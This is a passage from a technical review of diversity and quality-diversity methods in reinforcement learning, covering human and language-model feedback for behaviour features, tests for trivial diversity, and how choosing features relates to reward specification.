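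These tasks were also easier than they look, because QDHF only had to find the right weights for a linear map of inputs that the researchers had prepared. For the arm, the inputs were the sines and cosines of the summed joint angles, and the tip's position is exactly a weighted sum of these. For the maze, the inputs were the robot's positions at every step, including the last.

A third test generated images with Stable Diffusion. DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of about 20,000 image triplets, provided 10,000 judgements. The baseline generated the same number of images at random and kept those that best matched the text prompt. QDHF's images were further apart (0.52 against 0.41), but this is weak evidence because DreamSim also measured that distance. A blind study with human participants is more convincing. They called QDHF's set more diverse in 67% of comparisons and the baseline's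 in 25%, and they preferred QDHF's set by 58% to 32%.

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test on four simulated walking bodies. The judge's criterion was the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and the network had to infer this from whole trajectories. After 25,000 questions, the network put all three pairs in the right order for 31% to 72% of new triplets, depending on the body. Guessing would get about 17% right, and an autoencoder got 17% to 37%.

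Searches that used the foot-contact descriptor directly still had QD-scores about two to three times as high. A person would need about 35 hours to give those answers at five seconds per question, whereas the foot-contact descriptor takes a few lines of code. Writing the descriptor directly is therefore better when someone can name the quantity. Comparisons are meant for criteria that nobody can write down, and experiments with a simulated judge cannot show how well they work for those.

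### Labels instead of comparisons

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask for categories instead of comparisons. A person looks at a short stretch of behaviour and labels it as, for example, "running" or "jumping", or as irrelevant. Their method, SRSD, uses the labels as follows:

1. The agent first learns varied skills without feedback, using one reward for reaching unfamiliar states and another for making skills distinguishable.
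2. A network learns to predict the labels by giving each step a score for every category and adding up the scores over the stretch.
3. Each skill is assigned a category and receives an extra reward when the network recognises that category in its behaviour. The weight on this reward grows as labels come in.
4. The network picks the next stretches to label, choosing equally from those it assigns to each relevant category.

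The last step matters because relevant behaviour can be rare. With random selection, only 2% of the labels for a one-legged hopper fell in a relevant category, but with SRSD's selection more than half did for every body tested.

The main experiments used 1,400 simulated labels for each of four bodies. After the researchers fine-tuned the skills on a set of tasks, SRSD was more likely than not to beat each baseline, including three methods that discover skills without feedback and HaSD, which asks people which of two behaviours they prefer. Before fine-tuning, SRSD's lead over HaSD was not statistically clear. The comparison with the three no-feedback methods is not very informative, because the simulated labels came from the reward functions of the test tasks.

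A navigation experiment compares the two kinds of feedback more directly. The agent had to learn to reach between 2 and 16 sectors of a room. HaSD's coverage was already much worse with four sectors, while SRSD still covered them fairly evenly. A preference between two behaviours helps with a given category only if one of them belongs to it, which becomes less likely as the number of categories grows.

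Only one small test used labels from real people, who were the paper's own authors. They gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes for the version with four sectors, and the resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels. The human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time, partly because people accepted paths that ended just outside a sector.

Labels are quick to give, but they contain less information about similarity. If walks A and A′ are both labelled "walking", the labels do not show how far apart they should be, and SRSD's other rewards determine whether it learns both walks.

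### A language model as the judge

A language model can replace the person. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4 Turbo the coordinates of a robot and any object near it, and asks for a one-sentence description. A second model turns each sentence into a vector, and the angle between two vectors gives a "language distance". Training then resembles METRA, except that the features of consecutive states can be no further apart than the language distance between their descriptions, so a movement that leaves the description unchanged cannot change the features.

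In the main test, a robot arm started as far as possible from a cube. The skills moved the cube 0.5 m on average, five times as far as the skills from the best of the five baselines. At least part of this advantage came from instructions in the prompt for the model to report the distance between the gripper and the cube until the cube moved, and the cube's position after that. The baselines received all the observations without any such hint.

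Another prompt was meant to keep a four-legged robot in the northern half of a plane. It specified the robot's coordinates as the output in the north and one fixed sentence as the output anywhere in the south. All southern positions were therefore at distance zero from each other, and the robot learned skills that stayed in the north. By writing the prompt in English, the designer had chosen by hand which positions the features would distinguish.

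In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to score finished skills, noting that describing individual states becomes impractical as robots get more complex. A model that takes video as input describes a clip of each skill in a sentence, and the score is the average distance between the sentences. If the model classifies a clip as meaningless, every pair that includes it counts as zero, so random flailing does not add to the score. Skills learned by playing competitive games scored about twice as high as the best baseline on a four-legged robot and a humanoid, and 28% higher on a robot arm.

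The three numbers measure different things. The prompt for the first two robots was to describe the meaning of the behaviour. The prompt for the arm was to identify the region of the table it moved over, so a tap and a sweep in the same corner could get the same sentence. Neither paper checked the distances against human judgements of similarity.

A language model can also write the descriptor itself. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts the model for four relevant moments in a simulation, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, and for Python functions that extract information at those moments. People can read and correct this code, unlike a set of sentence vectors.

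### Adapting the features to DOMiNO

None of these methods uses successor features. The methods of Ding and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues produce one vector for a whole solution or trajectory, which is enough for a behaviour descriptor, but DOMiNO needs a vector φ(s, a) at every step. The natural adaptation is to train a network on single steps, average its output over each clip, and apply the triplet loss to the distance between the averages. The human judgements would then train the same kind of distance that DOMiNO maximises.

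Averaging φ over steps would lose some judgements. In the maze, the judge cared only about the robot's last position, but an average gives every step the same weight, and φ cannot distinguish the last step unless the state includes the time remaining.

SRSD needs less change, because its network already computes a score for each category at each step before summing over steps, and these per-step scores could serve as φ. The designer would first have to subtract the mean score across categories at each step, because adding the same number to every category's score could change the feature distance without changing the predicted labels. Language-guided skill discovery already computes φ from a single state, so DOMiNO could average it directly.

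### Where the judgements can mislead

Human judgements depend on what people can see. In the user study by Bobu and colleagues, ten people each answered 100 questions about a simulated robot arm, and some judged the same movements differently when they changed the viewing angle. The labellers in the SRSD test saw a still picture of the agent's path, which was enough to tell which sector it reached but would not show whether it walked or hopped. Ordinary video doesn't show how much force a motor applies, so two gaits could look identical even if only one would overheat a knee motor.

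People's judgements also depend on the question they are asked. "Which two move alike?" and "Which two end up in the same place?" can get opposite answers about the same clips. *VendiRL* (2025) shows how much the kind of similarity affects the trained skills. One similarity function produced eight skills that moved away from one another, while another produced skills that differed in how widely each one spread.

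Explaining a similarity question to participants can also tell them how to answer it. Bobu and colleagues told participants beforehand that the features of interest were the robot's distances from a table and a laptop, and they acknowledge that they almost "engineered" the participants' idea of similarity. The resulting features predicted those two distances about twice as well as a random network. They also worked about as well for a person whose answers were left out of training, but that person had heard the same explanation. Even with only two features, some participants struggled to trade them off.

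People may also disagree consistently. Suppose half the judges say A is more like A′ and half say it is more like B. Let x be the distance from A to A′ minus the distance from A to B. The two answers then contribute max(0, m + x) and max(0, m − x), which add up to 2m for every x between −m and m. The loss is flat over that range, so the judges' answers don't determine x within it. If 60% say A′, the loss is lowest at x = −m, where the majority is fully satisfied. The triplet loss therefore does not find a compromise, and a user who wants to respect both views would need separate features for each group. Wang and colleagues leave differing preferences to future work.

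Random mistakes are a smaller problem, but they still matter. When Ding and colleagues reversed 20% of the answers about the arm, the score for solutions found fell from 72.5 to 62.6 and the score for solutions kept fell from 56.4 to 35.4.

A network trained on early behaviours may be inaccurate on later ones. QDHF did much better on the arm when it spread the same number of questions over four rounds, though the last round still came halfway through the search. A related failure occurred in its image test, where QDHF produced day and night scenes but little other variety for the prompt "an image of urban downtown", probably because DreamSim had not learned to distinguish cityscapes well. Retraining the network also changes φ and therefore every distance, so DOMiNO would have to recompute the successor features of every policy and probably reset ℓ₀.

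### Checking the learned features

Hand-written features have most of these problems too, but they are harder to see. With comparisons, the judgements of what counts as similar are recorded as a list of answers, so anyone can hold some back from training and count how many the trained features predict correctly. In Ding and colleagues' arm experiment, this accuracy was closely related to the QD-score, so a user could tell during training whether more answers were needed.

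Ordering more triplets correctly does not always produce a higher QD-score. On a simulated cheetah, Wang and colleagues' full method ordered 56% of triplets correctly and their simplest variant only 35%, yet the simplest variant's QD-score was 60% higher. The answers are easier to inspect than the features, which are the output of a neural network. Those features can fit every recorded answer and still be wrong for a behaviour that nobody has compared.

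Test triplets made from clips early in training show whether the network learned from the answers it received. But a diversity method then searches for policies that the network places far apart, including any it places far apart by mistake. A user should therefore save some questions for triplets drawn from the final set of policies, as well as watching those policies.

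## Checking whether a diverse set really behaves differently

The feature distance available at the end of a DOMiNO run was also the training objective. A set can score well on it through differences that its user would ignore, which is called trivial diversity. Trivial diversity has several causes, and a different test detects each one.

### Mirror images

Zahavy and colleagues found that, on two simple Control Suite tasks, the first two policies from Diverse Successive Policies made the same movement in opposite directions, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The tasks were Cartpole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and Reacher, where a jointed arm reaches for a target. Later policies were harder to tell apart by eye, although some learned to balance the pole while moving. Without a diversity reward, the agent tended to move in only one direction.

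Two gaits that are mirror images can be far apart in feature space. Suppose one walker limps with its left foot down 80% of the time and its right foot down 20%, and another does the reverse. With left and right contact as features, the distance between them is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85. The walk and the hop from the earlier example were only 0.5 apart, even with a feature for "both feet down".

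To detect this, a user can compute each distance again after swapping the left and right features of one policy and reversing the sign of any sideways movement. If the new distance is close to zero, the features of one policy nearly match those of the other's mirror image. Building the symmetry into the features is riskier. If the designer replaces the two contact features with their sum, both limps and an even walk average 1, so the features no longer distinguish a limp from an even walk.

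Whether a mirror image is trivial depends on what the set is for. An engineer choosing a gait by its looks would count the two limps as one, but an engineer preparing for a motor failure in either leg would need both.

### Movement with no effect

*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a simulated football game, in which one player stands idle behind the attack and whose actions don't affect the play. A measure that compares the actions of two policies still counts every difference in the idle player's actions, so two teams that attack in the same way can get a high diversity score.

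Successor features have the same problem if φ includes actions. Suppose the idle player always presses "pass" under one policy and "shoot" under another, and neither button does anything without the ball. With one feature per action, the policies are √2 apart. DOMiNO's repulsive reward then gives each policy 1 per step for pressing its own button.

The optimality constraint doesn't help, because useless button presses don't reduce extrinsic reward. A strict constraint could even make the problem worse, since it rules out differences that reduce reward and leaves the ones that don't.

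### Extreme postures

Maximising distance tends to push policies to the edge of what the constraint allows. Suppose a standing walker can hold its left knee at any angle from 0° to 60° and still earn enough reward, and the nearest other policy holds it at 20°. The squared distance is 400 at 0° and reaches its maximum of 1,600 at 60°. This happens because squared distance is convex, and a convex function over a convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point.

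Averaging also favours keeping still. A walker that swings its knee between 20° and 60° averages about 40°, so it scores lower than one that locks the knee at 60°.

When Zahavy and colleagues removed the task reward, the walker held still postures that resembled yoga exercises under both older objectives, one based on discrimination and the other on worst-case reward. Combining the worst-case objective with an explicit diversity reward instead produced crawling, kneeling backwards and flick-flacks.

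Two extreme postures may look different but still be exaggerations of one style. It is a warning sign if every policy in a set barely earns the required reward, because each has then given up as much reward as it was allowed to in order to be different. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that DOMiNO tends to find such policies.

Setting a target distance limits the exaggeration. With the target ℓ₀ at 0.25, the standing policies in a set ended up about 0.25 apart, even without the optimality constraint. RePPO, by Hedayatian and colleagues, uses a repulsion that fades as policies move apart, so it does little to push distant policies further apart.

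### Estimation noise

Part of a measured distance is chance, because the successor features are averages over a limited number of steps. Suppose 50 features each have a variance of 1 and no policy can influence them, like the readings of broken sensors. For each policy, the user averages 100 independent samples. Each average has a variance of 1/100, so the difference between two averages has a variance of 2/100. The expected squared distance between two identical policies is therefore

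50 × 2/100 = 1.

A real difference is hard to detect against this background. If two policies also differ by 0.5 in a feature they do control, the expected squared distance rises from 1 to 1.25, but chance alone typically moves the measured squared distance by about 0.2 in either direction.

With 10,000 samples, the chance part falls to 0.01. But consecutive steps resemble each other, so a long run contains far fewer independent samples than steps. In the experiments with Diverse Successive Policies, Zahavy and colleagues averaged features over runs of 1,000 steps, and the policies took about 50 steps to settle into their long-run behaviour. If samples 50 steps apart count as independent, one run provides about 20 of them. The broken sensors would then put identical policies about 2.2 apart. (The steps before a policy settles also bias the averages, by about 5% according to the paper.)

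Splitting the runs into two halves removes the inflation. The user estimates ψᵢ − ψⱼ separately from each half, then takes the inner product of the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the expected value of the inner product is the true squared distance. For identical policies, the inner product averages zero, although a single result can be negative.

Noise in features that a policy does not control affects the score more than it affects training, because the policy cannot earn reward by changing those features. The noise can still make the wrong policy look like the nearest neighbour.

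### Distance between states

Fu and colleagues argue that many diversity measures are flawed at a more basic level because they ignore how far apart states are. Their example is a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent travels from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Policies 1 and 2 stay close to the diagonal, while policy 3 follows the edge. Most people would say policy 1 is more like policy 2 than like policy 3.

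| Measure | Policies 1 and 2 | Policies 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Small | Large |
| Actions: KL divergence | Infinite | Infinite |
| Actions: Jensen–Shannon divergence over whole paths | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Actions: share of visited states with different actions | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Actions: Euclidean distance | 2.6 | 1 |
| Positions: Euclidean distance | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Positions: earth mover's distance | 5.7 | 11.3 |

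Only the comparison within a row matters. The first two action measures give both pairs the same value, and the other two put them in the wrong order. Policies 1 and 3 choose different actions only in the starting cell. After that they are in different cells, and the example treats their actions in cells they never visit as the same. The last two rows use the distance between positions and agree with human judgement. (The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least total movement needed to turn one set of positions into the other.)

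A different weakness of occupancy measures is that they cannot rank policies by similarity when the policies visit disjoint states. Policies 4 and 5 visit none of the cells that policy 3 visits along the way. People would say policy 4 is closer to policy 3 than policy 5 is, because both 3 and 4 tend to visit the upper edge, but measures based only on occupancy put 4 and 5 equally far from 3.

Each path spends a ninth of its time in each of nine cells. If the feature map is one-hot, with a separate 0-or-1 feature for each cell, two paths that share only the start and the goal differ in 14 cells, so their squared distance is 14 × (1/9)², or about 0.17. The distance is the same wherever those cells are. One-hot features therefore build in the assumption that every pair of different states is equally dissimilar, so being one cell away counts as much as being on the far side of the grid.

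The proposed remedy puts a distance between states into the measure:

D(πᵢ, πⱼ) = average of g(d(s, s′)),

where s is a state from policy i, s′ is a state from policy j, d is the distance between them, and g is a function that turns this distance into a score. The comparison happens before the averaging. With coordinates as features, DOMiNO compares only average positions, so a path that bends above the diagonal and then below it can look the same as one that follows the diagonal.

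The resulting method, SIPO, has two versions. The Gaussian version penalises a new policy by exp(−d²/2σ²) for visiting states near those of earlier policies. The Wasserstein version trains a network to score the new policy's states higher than an earlier policy's, while limiting how quickly the score can change between nearby states.

The Gaussian version solves the ranking problem only at short distances. With the paper's setting of σ² = 0.02, the penalty for two states 0.5 apart is only 0.002. For policies much further apart, the penalty is close to zero whatever the distance, as it is with an occupancy measure.

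SIPO trains policies one at a time, each maximising the task reward while staying at least a distance δ from every earlier policy. DOMiNO instead maximises diversity subject to a constraint on reward. Fu and colleagues prove that if each step finds the best available policy, training one at a time with a threshold of δ/2 gives at least as much total reward as the best set trained jointly with a threshold of δ. In a navigation test with five landmarks, policies trained one at a time reached an average of 4.5 landmarks, compared with 2.2 for policies trained together.

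### Counting football strategies

To count distinct strategies in the football game, the researchers reduced each winning attack to a passing route. They recorded which attacker was nearest the ball at each step, dropped the steps when nobody was close to it, and merged repeats. Two policies counted as the same if they produced the same sequence of players. The table gives averages over three runs:

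| Task | Policies in set | SIPO, Gaussian | SIPO, Wasserstein | DIPG | RSPO | Ordinary runs with new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Counter-attack | 4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Corner kick | 4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Three attackers against one defender | 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 | Not reported |

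DIPG is Masood and Doshi-Velez's method, which compares distributions with a Gaussian kernel. RSPO rewards a policy for choosing different actions from earlier policies.

With ten policies, the Wasserstein version of SIPO averaged 5.7 strategies, clearly more than DIPG's 3.7 and RSPO's 2.3. With four policies on the same task, it averaged 3.0, against 2.7 for ordinary training with different random seeds, a difference of one strategy in one of the three runs. RSPO did worse than ordinary training. SIPO's advantage over ordinary training was larger on the counter-attack and corner tasks. The most important comparison, between ten SIPO policies and ten ordinary runs, is missing.

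Distinct strategies were not always good. Among the counter-attack policies the paper illustrates, the first won 48% of its games and the fourth won 17%. Using passing routes to tell strategies apart is also a choice of features. With this choice, an attack down the left and its mirror image down the right count as two strategies if different players take part.

Adding every player's actions to the Gaussian version of the comparison reduced the count from 3.3 to 2.3 for counter-attacks and from 2.7 to 1.0 for corners, but made no difference with only three attackers. This fits the idle-footballer explanation, because a team of eleven has more players whose actions don't matter.

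SIPO's remedy depends on a meaningful distance between states. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a state representation in which the relevant objects are listed separately. For football, they used the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. The designer therefore chooses a distance between states instead of choosing features, and still has to decide which quantities to include and how to scale them.

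The idle footballer is still a problem, because moving to a different corner of the pitch changes the state and increases the distance, even though the attack is the same.

### Comparing the set with independent runs

The first check is to train an ordinary policy for each policy in the set, using only the extrinsic reward and a different random seed each time. It comes first because the later checks need these policies for comparison.

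The variety that new random seeds produce depends heavily on the task. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of an ice hockey game. In 20 independent runs, the agents learned only two ways to score, a snap shot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven.

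The next method, RAID, trains agents one after another and gives no reward for a strategy that an earlier agent found. Two strategies count as similar if they use the same type of shot from positions within 2 m of each other, a rule based on feedback from the game's developers. Ten rounds of RAID produced the original two strategies and eight more.

The rule guarantees that the ten strategies differ by its own definition, so their number is not evidence that the definition is good. The 20 ordinary runs, however, show that repeating the training would not have produced the same variety.

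The runs should be independent. If the ten DOMiNO policies trained without a diversity reward shared one network, as its diverse policies do, that could have made them more alike than policies from separate runs. Diverse Successive Policies resets the network for each new policy and reports a little diversity even without a diversity reward.

### Rescoring with other features

The next step is to measure the diverse set and the ordinary set with features not used in training. If the policies differ only in the training features, the diverse set should score little better than the ordinary one.

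Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid. They left joint torques out of the inputs to the diversity measures, then scored each set of four policies by how far apart the policies' torques were. The Wasserstein version of SIPO scored 0.71, the Gaussian version and RSPO both scored 0.53, and DIPG scored 0.12. Their reimplementation of DOMiNO scored 0.01.

The DOMiNO result is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence. It comes from a competitor's reimplementation, which may not be as well tuned as the original. The methods also gave up different amounts of reward. SIPO's policies earned on average about 71% of the return of ordinary training, below the 90% that an optimality ratio of 0.9 would require. And the test was not really independent of what RSPO optimizes, because RSPO already rewards different actions, which largely determine the torques.

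A new measure can also mislead. The researchers first scored football policies by state entropy, which measures how widely the visited states are spread. In one counter-attack comparison, four ordinary runs scored 0.0397 and SIPO's policies 0.0378. But the researchers watched the games and saw that the ordinary policies kept passing to the same player, while SIPO had found four different passing strategies. Variation in shooting positions had raised the ordinary policies' entropy. The user should therefore try several new measures and examine the cause of any disagreement between them.

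### Changing the scale

The choice of units can change which policy is nearest, so a result should not depend on a single scaling. Before looking at the results, the user can choose two or three reasonable scalings, such as physical units, each feature's possible range, and its standard deviation across the ordinary runs. Dividing by the standard deviation expresses every difference relative to the variation that new seeds produce by chance. The standard deviation needs a minimum value, or a feature that hardly varies between ordinary runs will dominate the distance.

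For each scaling, the user lists every policy's nearest neighbour. If the neighbours stay the same across scalings, the grouping does not depend on the units. If they change, any claim about which policies are alike has to specify the scaling.

Splitting each squared distance into the contribution from each feature also helps. In the earlier example of two walkers whose foot contacts differed by 0.3 and −0.2, the left foot contributed 0.09 of the total of 0.13, or 69%. If one feature contributes nearly all the distance throughout a set of ten policies, they probably differ in only one quantity.

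### Sorting clips blind

Watching the policies can reveal differences and similarities that no feature captures, but someone who knows the scores may see what they expect. A fairer test is to mix unlabelled clips from the diverse set and the ordinary runs, then have people who will use the policies sort them into piles of similar behaviour. If the ten diverse policies end up in two piles and the ordinary ones do too, the diversity reward has achieved little for these users.

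There should be several clips of each policy, with different starting positions. Clips of the same policy should end up in the same pile, and how often they do shows how reliable the sorting is. Adding a few mirrored clips shows whether these users treat reflections as different.

The video clips should cover several strides. The pictures in the papers on Diverse Successive Policies and DOMiNO overlay a few frames from a short stretch of each run, for example ten frames from a window of 30. Zahavy and colleagues used the same stretch for every policy in a picture, but two walkers with identical gaits can be at different points in their stride during that stretch, so they would appear in different postures.

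### Testing whether the differences are useful

The last check is whether the set helps with something the user needs. DOMiNO's adaptation experiment tested whether a set of policies performs better than a single policy when the environment changes. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten policies on the walker's standing and walking tasks, then changed the simulation without retraining them. Four of the changes came from a published suite of kinematic and dynamic disturbances. The fifth repeatedly switched off the first two joints for a short time.

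For each change, the test worked as follows:

1. Run each of the ten policies for 10 trials.
2. Pick the policy with the highest reward.
3. Run it for another 40 trials.
4. Divide its average reward by that of a single ordinary policy in the same changed environment.

DOMiNO did about as well as the ordinary policy when the changes were small, and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward when they were large. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did no better than one, so choosing the best of ten does not explain the gain. The test used 100 selection trials, but about 30 in total were enough to beat the single policy. The ratio somewhat overstates the result, because every method's reward fell as the changes grew, and a policy that doubles a low reward may still walk poorly.

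The experiment supports diversity in joint positions and velocities more than it supports DOMiNO's way of enforcing the reward constraint. A well-tuned version of SMERL, which combines the two rewards differently, did about as well with the same diversity reward. The experiment did not compare different feature maps.

Results on a second simulated body, BipedalWalker, were weaker. Diversity helped when the dimensions of its legs changed. Adding obstacles sharply reduced performance. Diversity still helped with stumps and pits, but for stairs the paper reports only that it did no harm.

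The choice of which changes to test also specifies which differences matter. A set that varies how much each leg works has an advantage if the left knee fails, while one that varies the direction of travel is more useful if the robot has to get round a wall. In the adaptation tests in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, results differed between hurdles and gravity, as described earlier. PPGA, an evolutionary method, also beat QDAC when the humanoid's left knee motor failed, but QDAC did best when the ant had to get round a wall.

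A researcher who knows the features can easily pick tests that favor those features, even without meaning to. For instance, switching off joints is a natural test for policies trained to differ in joint positions. It is safer to choose the tests before the features, or to take the tests from a record of real failures.

The hockey project had such a record, because human playtesters had already found exploits in an older version of the game. Fuchs and colleagues ran RAID on that version and showed the results to the development team. Six of the strategies matched the playtesters' exploits.

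## Is choosing features a form of reward specification?

An engineer who cannot write a reward for the right gait could train several gaits on a rough reward and pick one, as Zahavy and colleagues suggest in their paper on Diverse Successive Policies. This is attractive because people often recognise a good gait more easily than they can describe one. But the engineer still has to choose the features, which arguably poses the same problem as writing the reward.

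Suppose the engineer rewards forward speed, uses joint positions as features, and realises only later that the robot has to walk quietly. The argument then runs as follows:

1. DOMiNO and Diverse Successive Policies both build their diversity rewards from weighted sums of the features.
2. The features therefore fix the family of rewards that can push policies apart. Here it contains only weighted sums of joint positions.
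3. None of these sums measures how hard the feet hit the ground, so training never rewards a policy for being louder or quieter than the others.
4. To make the method look for quiet gaits, the engineer would have to add a feature for impact force. That requires knowing that noise matters, and an engineer who knew this could have put noise into the reward.

Step 3 is about what training optimizes for, so a quiet gait could still arise by accident, just as DOMiNiC's robot took different routes without any feature for the route. Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because knowing that noise matters is not enough to write a reward.

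### What the designer has to know

To write a reward of the form w·φ, an engineer has to choose which quantities go into φ and what weight each one gets. The sign of a weight determines whether leaning forward, for example, is rewarded or penalized, and its size determines how much leaning forward counts relative to speed.

A diversity method needs a list of features and a scale for each, but no signs, because the distance between two policies is the same whichever of them leans further forward. Writing a reward that uses ten features means choosing one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs, a choice that a feature map doesn't require. This helps an engineer who knows that posture matters but not which posture is best.

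Choosing a feature does not specify whether more or less of it is better, so the choice can also encourage harmful behaviour. If the engineer adds impact force to the features, the method searches for gaits that hit the ground hard as well as gaits that hit it softly. A policy that already hits the ground harder than its nearest neighbour earns diversity reward for hitting it even harder. Features that measure harmful quantities therefore need more care than features that measure neutral ones.

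In another respect, a feature map specifies far more than a reward does. A reward assigns one number to each state-action pair, whereas a feature map determines how similar any two state-action pairs are. Adding constants to the features or rotating them does not change the feature distance, so only the distances between feature vectors matter. There are N(N − 1)/2 of these for N state-action pairs. The walker's four contact patterns therefore have four rewards and six distances, while 1,000 state-action pairs have 1,000 rewards and 499,500 distances.

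A few functions determine all half a million numbers, just as a short formula determines a reward, so the count is a poor measure of effort. It does indicate how much goes unchecked. An engineer can test a reward by checking whether particular situations get sensible scores, but testing a feature map requires comparing situations two at a time.

However, a poor feature map usually does less damage than a wrong reward, which misdirects every policy. With a poor feature map, ten policies may differ in useless ways, but DOMiNO's first policy trains only on the task reward and is no worse than it would have been without the diversity method.

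### A family of rewards made explicit

Most diversity papers leave the family of rewards implicit. *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* defines it at the outset. Zahavy and colleagues assume that future tasks differ only in their rewards, and that every reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ, with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. Once a reward arrives, the agent uses whichever policy in its set has the highest value under it. The problem is to prepare a set that does as well as possible under the least favourable reward:

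maximise over sets of n policies: min over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of maxᵢ w·ψᵢ.

Their algorithm builds the set one policy at a time:

1. Train a policy on a randomly chosen w.
2. Find the w under which the best policy in the current set does worst.
3. Train a new policy on that reward.
4. If the new policy does better under that reward than the set's best policy did, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

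They prove that each added policy strictly improves the worst case, and that when the algorithm stops, no single further policy would improve it.

The guarantee covers only rewards in the chosen family. Take the left and right foot contacts as features, and suppose the first policy is the walk A, with ψ = (0.5, 0.5). The worst reward for A has weights of about (−0.71, −0.71), which penalise contact by either foot. The best policy under this reward lies down with both feet in the air and scores 0. With that policy in the set, the set's best value is at least 0 for every reward in the family. No set can have a higher worst-case value, because w = 0 gives every policy a value of 0. The algorithm therefore stops with one policy that walks and one that lies down, and it does not search for the hop because adding it could not raise the worst-case value.

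The limit on w matters as much as the features. Zahavy and colleagues note that their method would behave differently if each weight could independently take any value from −1 to 1. Because their features are never negative, the worst reward would then always have a weight of −1 on every feature, whatever policies the set contained. Every round would train on the same reward, so the method would no longer encourage the policies to differ. Limiting the length of w makes the worst-case reward weight some features more heavily than others, and which features these are changes as the set grows.

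One experiment used a 10 × 10 grid containing several kinds of item, with one feature for each kind and one for empty cells. The researchers tested sets of policies on 500 rewards drawn at random from the family. Their method, worst-case training, needed four policies to reach an average value of 0.1, while two simpler methods needed seven and nine. One of these trained each policy on a single feature, and the other used random weights. This is good evidence that worst-case training prepares an agent efficiently for rewards in the family. The test could not show how the agent would do on tasks that depend on something else, such as the order in which it collects the items.

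### When a relevant feature is missing

Research on reward design distinguishes wrong weights from missing features. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. The designer does not think of lava, so the reward does not cover it. When lava later lies on the shortest route, the robot drives into it.

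Their remedy treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average features of a robot that follows them in the training environment. The probability that the designer really meant w is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the probability before seeing the written reward, and a larger β assumes a more careful designer. Z(w) corrects for how well the other rewards that the designer could have written would have done under w. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero, and the weight on lava has no effect on either the exponential or Z(w). The written reward therefore gives no information about lava. The robot plans for the worst case among the weights that remain plausible, and so it goes round.

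This works because φ contains an entry for lava. If lava and dirt had identical features, every w would give them the same reward, and inference about w could not separate them. A diversity method would likewise assign zero distance between a route through lava and a route over dirt. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, again assumes that the features are specified in advance, either written by hand or learned by another method.

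Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a harder case with no lava indicator. Each type of terrain produced 50 noisy sensor readings, and the designer had examples only of dirt, grass and target. In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to the readings. The robot avoided lava about as well as it had with an indicator, because the readings for lava differed from those for safe terrain, and the fitted reward did not settle whether those differences were good or bad. In the other version, a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used only these labels. All the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target.

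The raw readings kept a difference that nobody had thought of, while the classifier, which the designer had built around known categories, lost much of it. This comparison favours choosing broad features for φ over a short list of familiar ones.

Recording the information is still not enough if no weighted sum can use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain recorded as red, green and blue values, where a weighted sum of those values is unlikely to produce the intended reward. Suppose there is only one feature, redness, with a value of 0.2 for grass, 0.5 for dirt and 0.8 for lava. A positive weight makes lava best and a negative one makes grass best, so no weight makes dirt best. Feature distance fails here too, because a robot that spends half its time on grass and half on lava has the same average redness, 0.5, as one that stays on dirt.

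### One-hot features are not neutral

One answer to the argument would be to find features that favour no difference between policies over any other. One-hot features, with one entry per state, are the obvious candidate because they omit nothing about which states a policy visits and do not require the designer to decide which states are alike.

Suppose two policies visit no states in common, and each spreads its time evenly over ten states. Their successor features differ by 0.1 in 20 entries, so the squared distance is 20 × 0.1² = 0.2. If each policy instead stays in a single state of its own, the successor features differ by 1 in two entries, and the squared distance is 2. The policies share no states in either case, but the squared distance is ten times as large when each stays in one state.

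DOMiNO's repulsive reward would strengthen this preference during training. With one-hot features, the reward in a state is the share of time the policy spends there minus the share its nearest neighbour spends there. A policy that divides its time evenly among ten states its neighbour never visits receives a reward of 0.1 in each. If it starts spending 19% of its time in one state and 9% in each of the others, it receives 0.19 in the first and 0.09 in the rest, which encourages it to spend even more time in the first.

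A task such as walking rules out standing still, but a weaker preference for short, repetitive gaits remains, although nobody chose the features for that reason. The squared distance between two gaits is 0.1 if each cycles through 20 states that the other never visits, and 0.05 if each cycles through 40.

The preference comes from the features and the objective together. For the same two pairs of policies, three objectives from the work of Zahavy and colleagues give the following scores, where higher is better:

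| Objective | Each policy spread over ten states | Each policy in one state |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (DOMiNO) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Negative inner product (Diverse Successive Policies) | 0 | 0 |
| Value under the worst-case reward | −0.22 | −0.71 |

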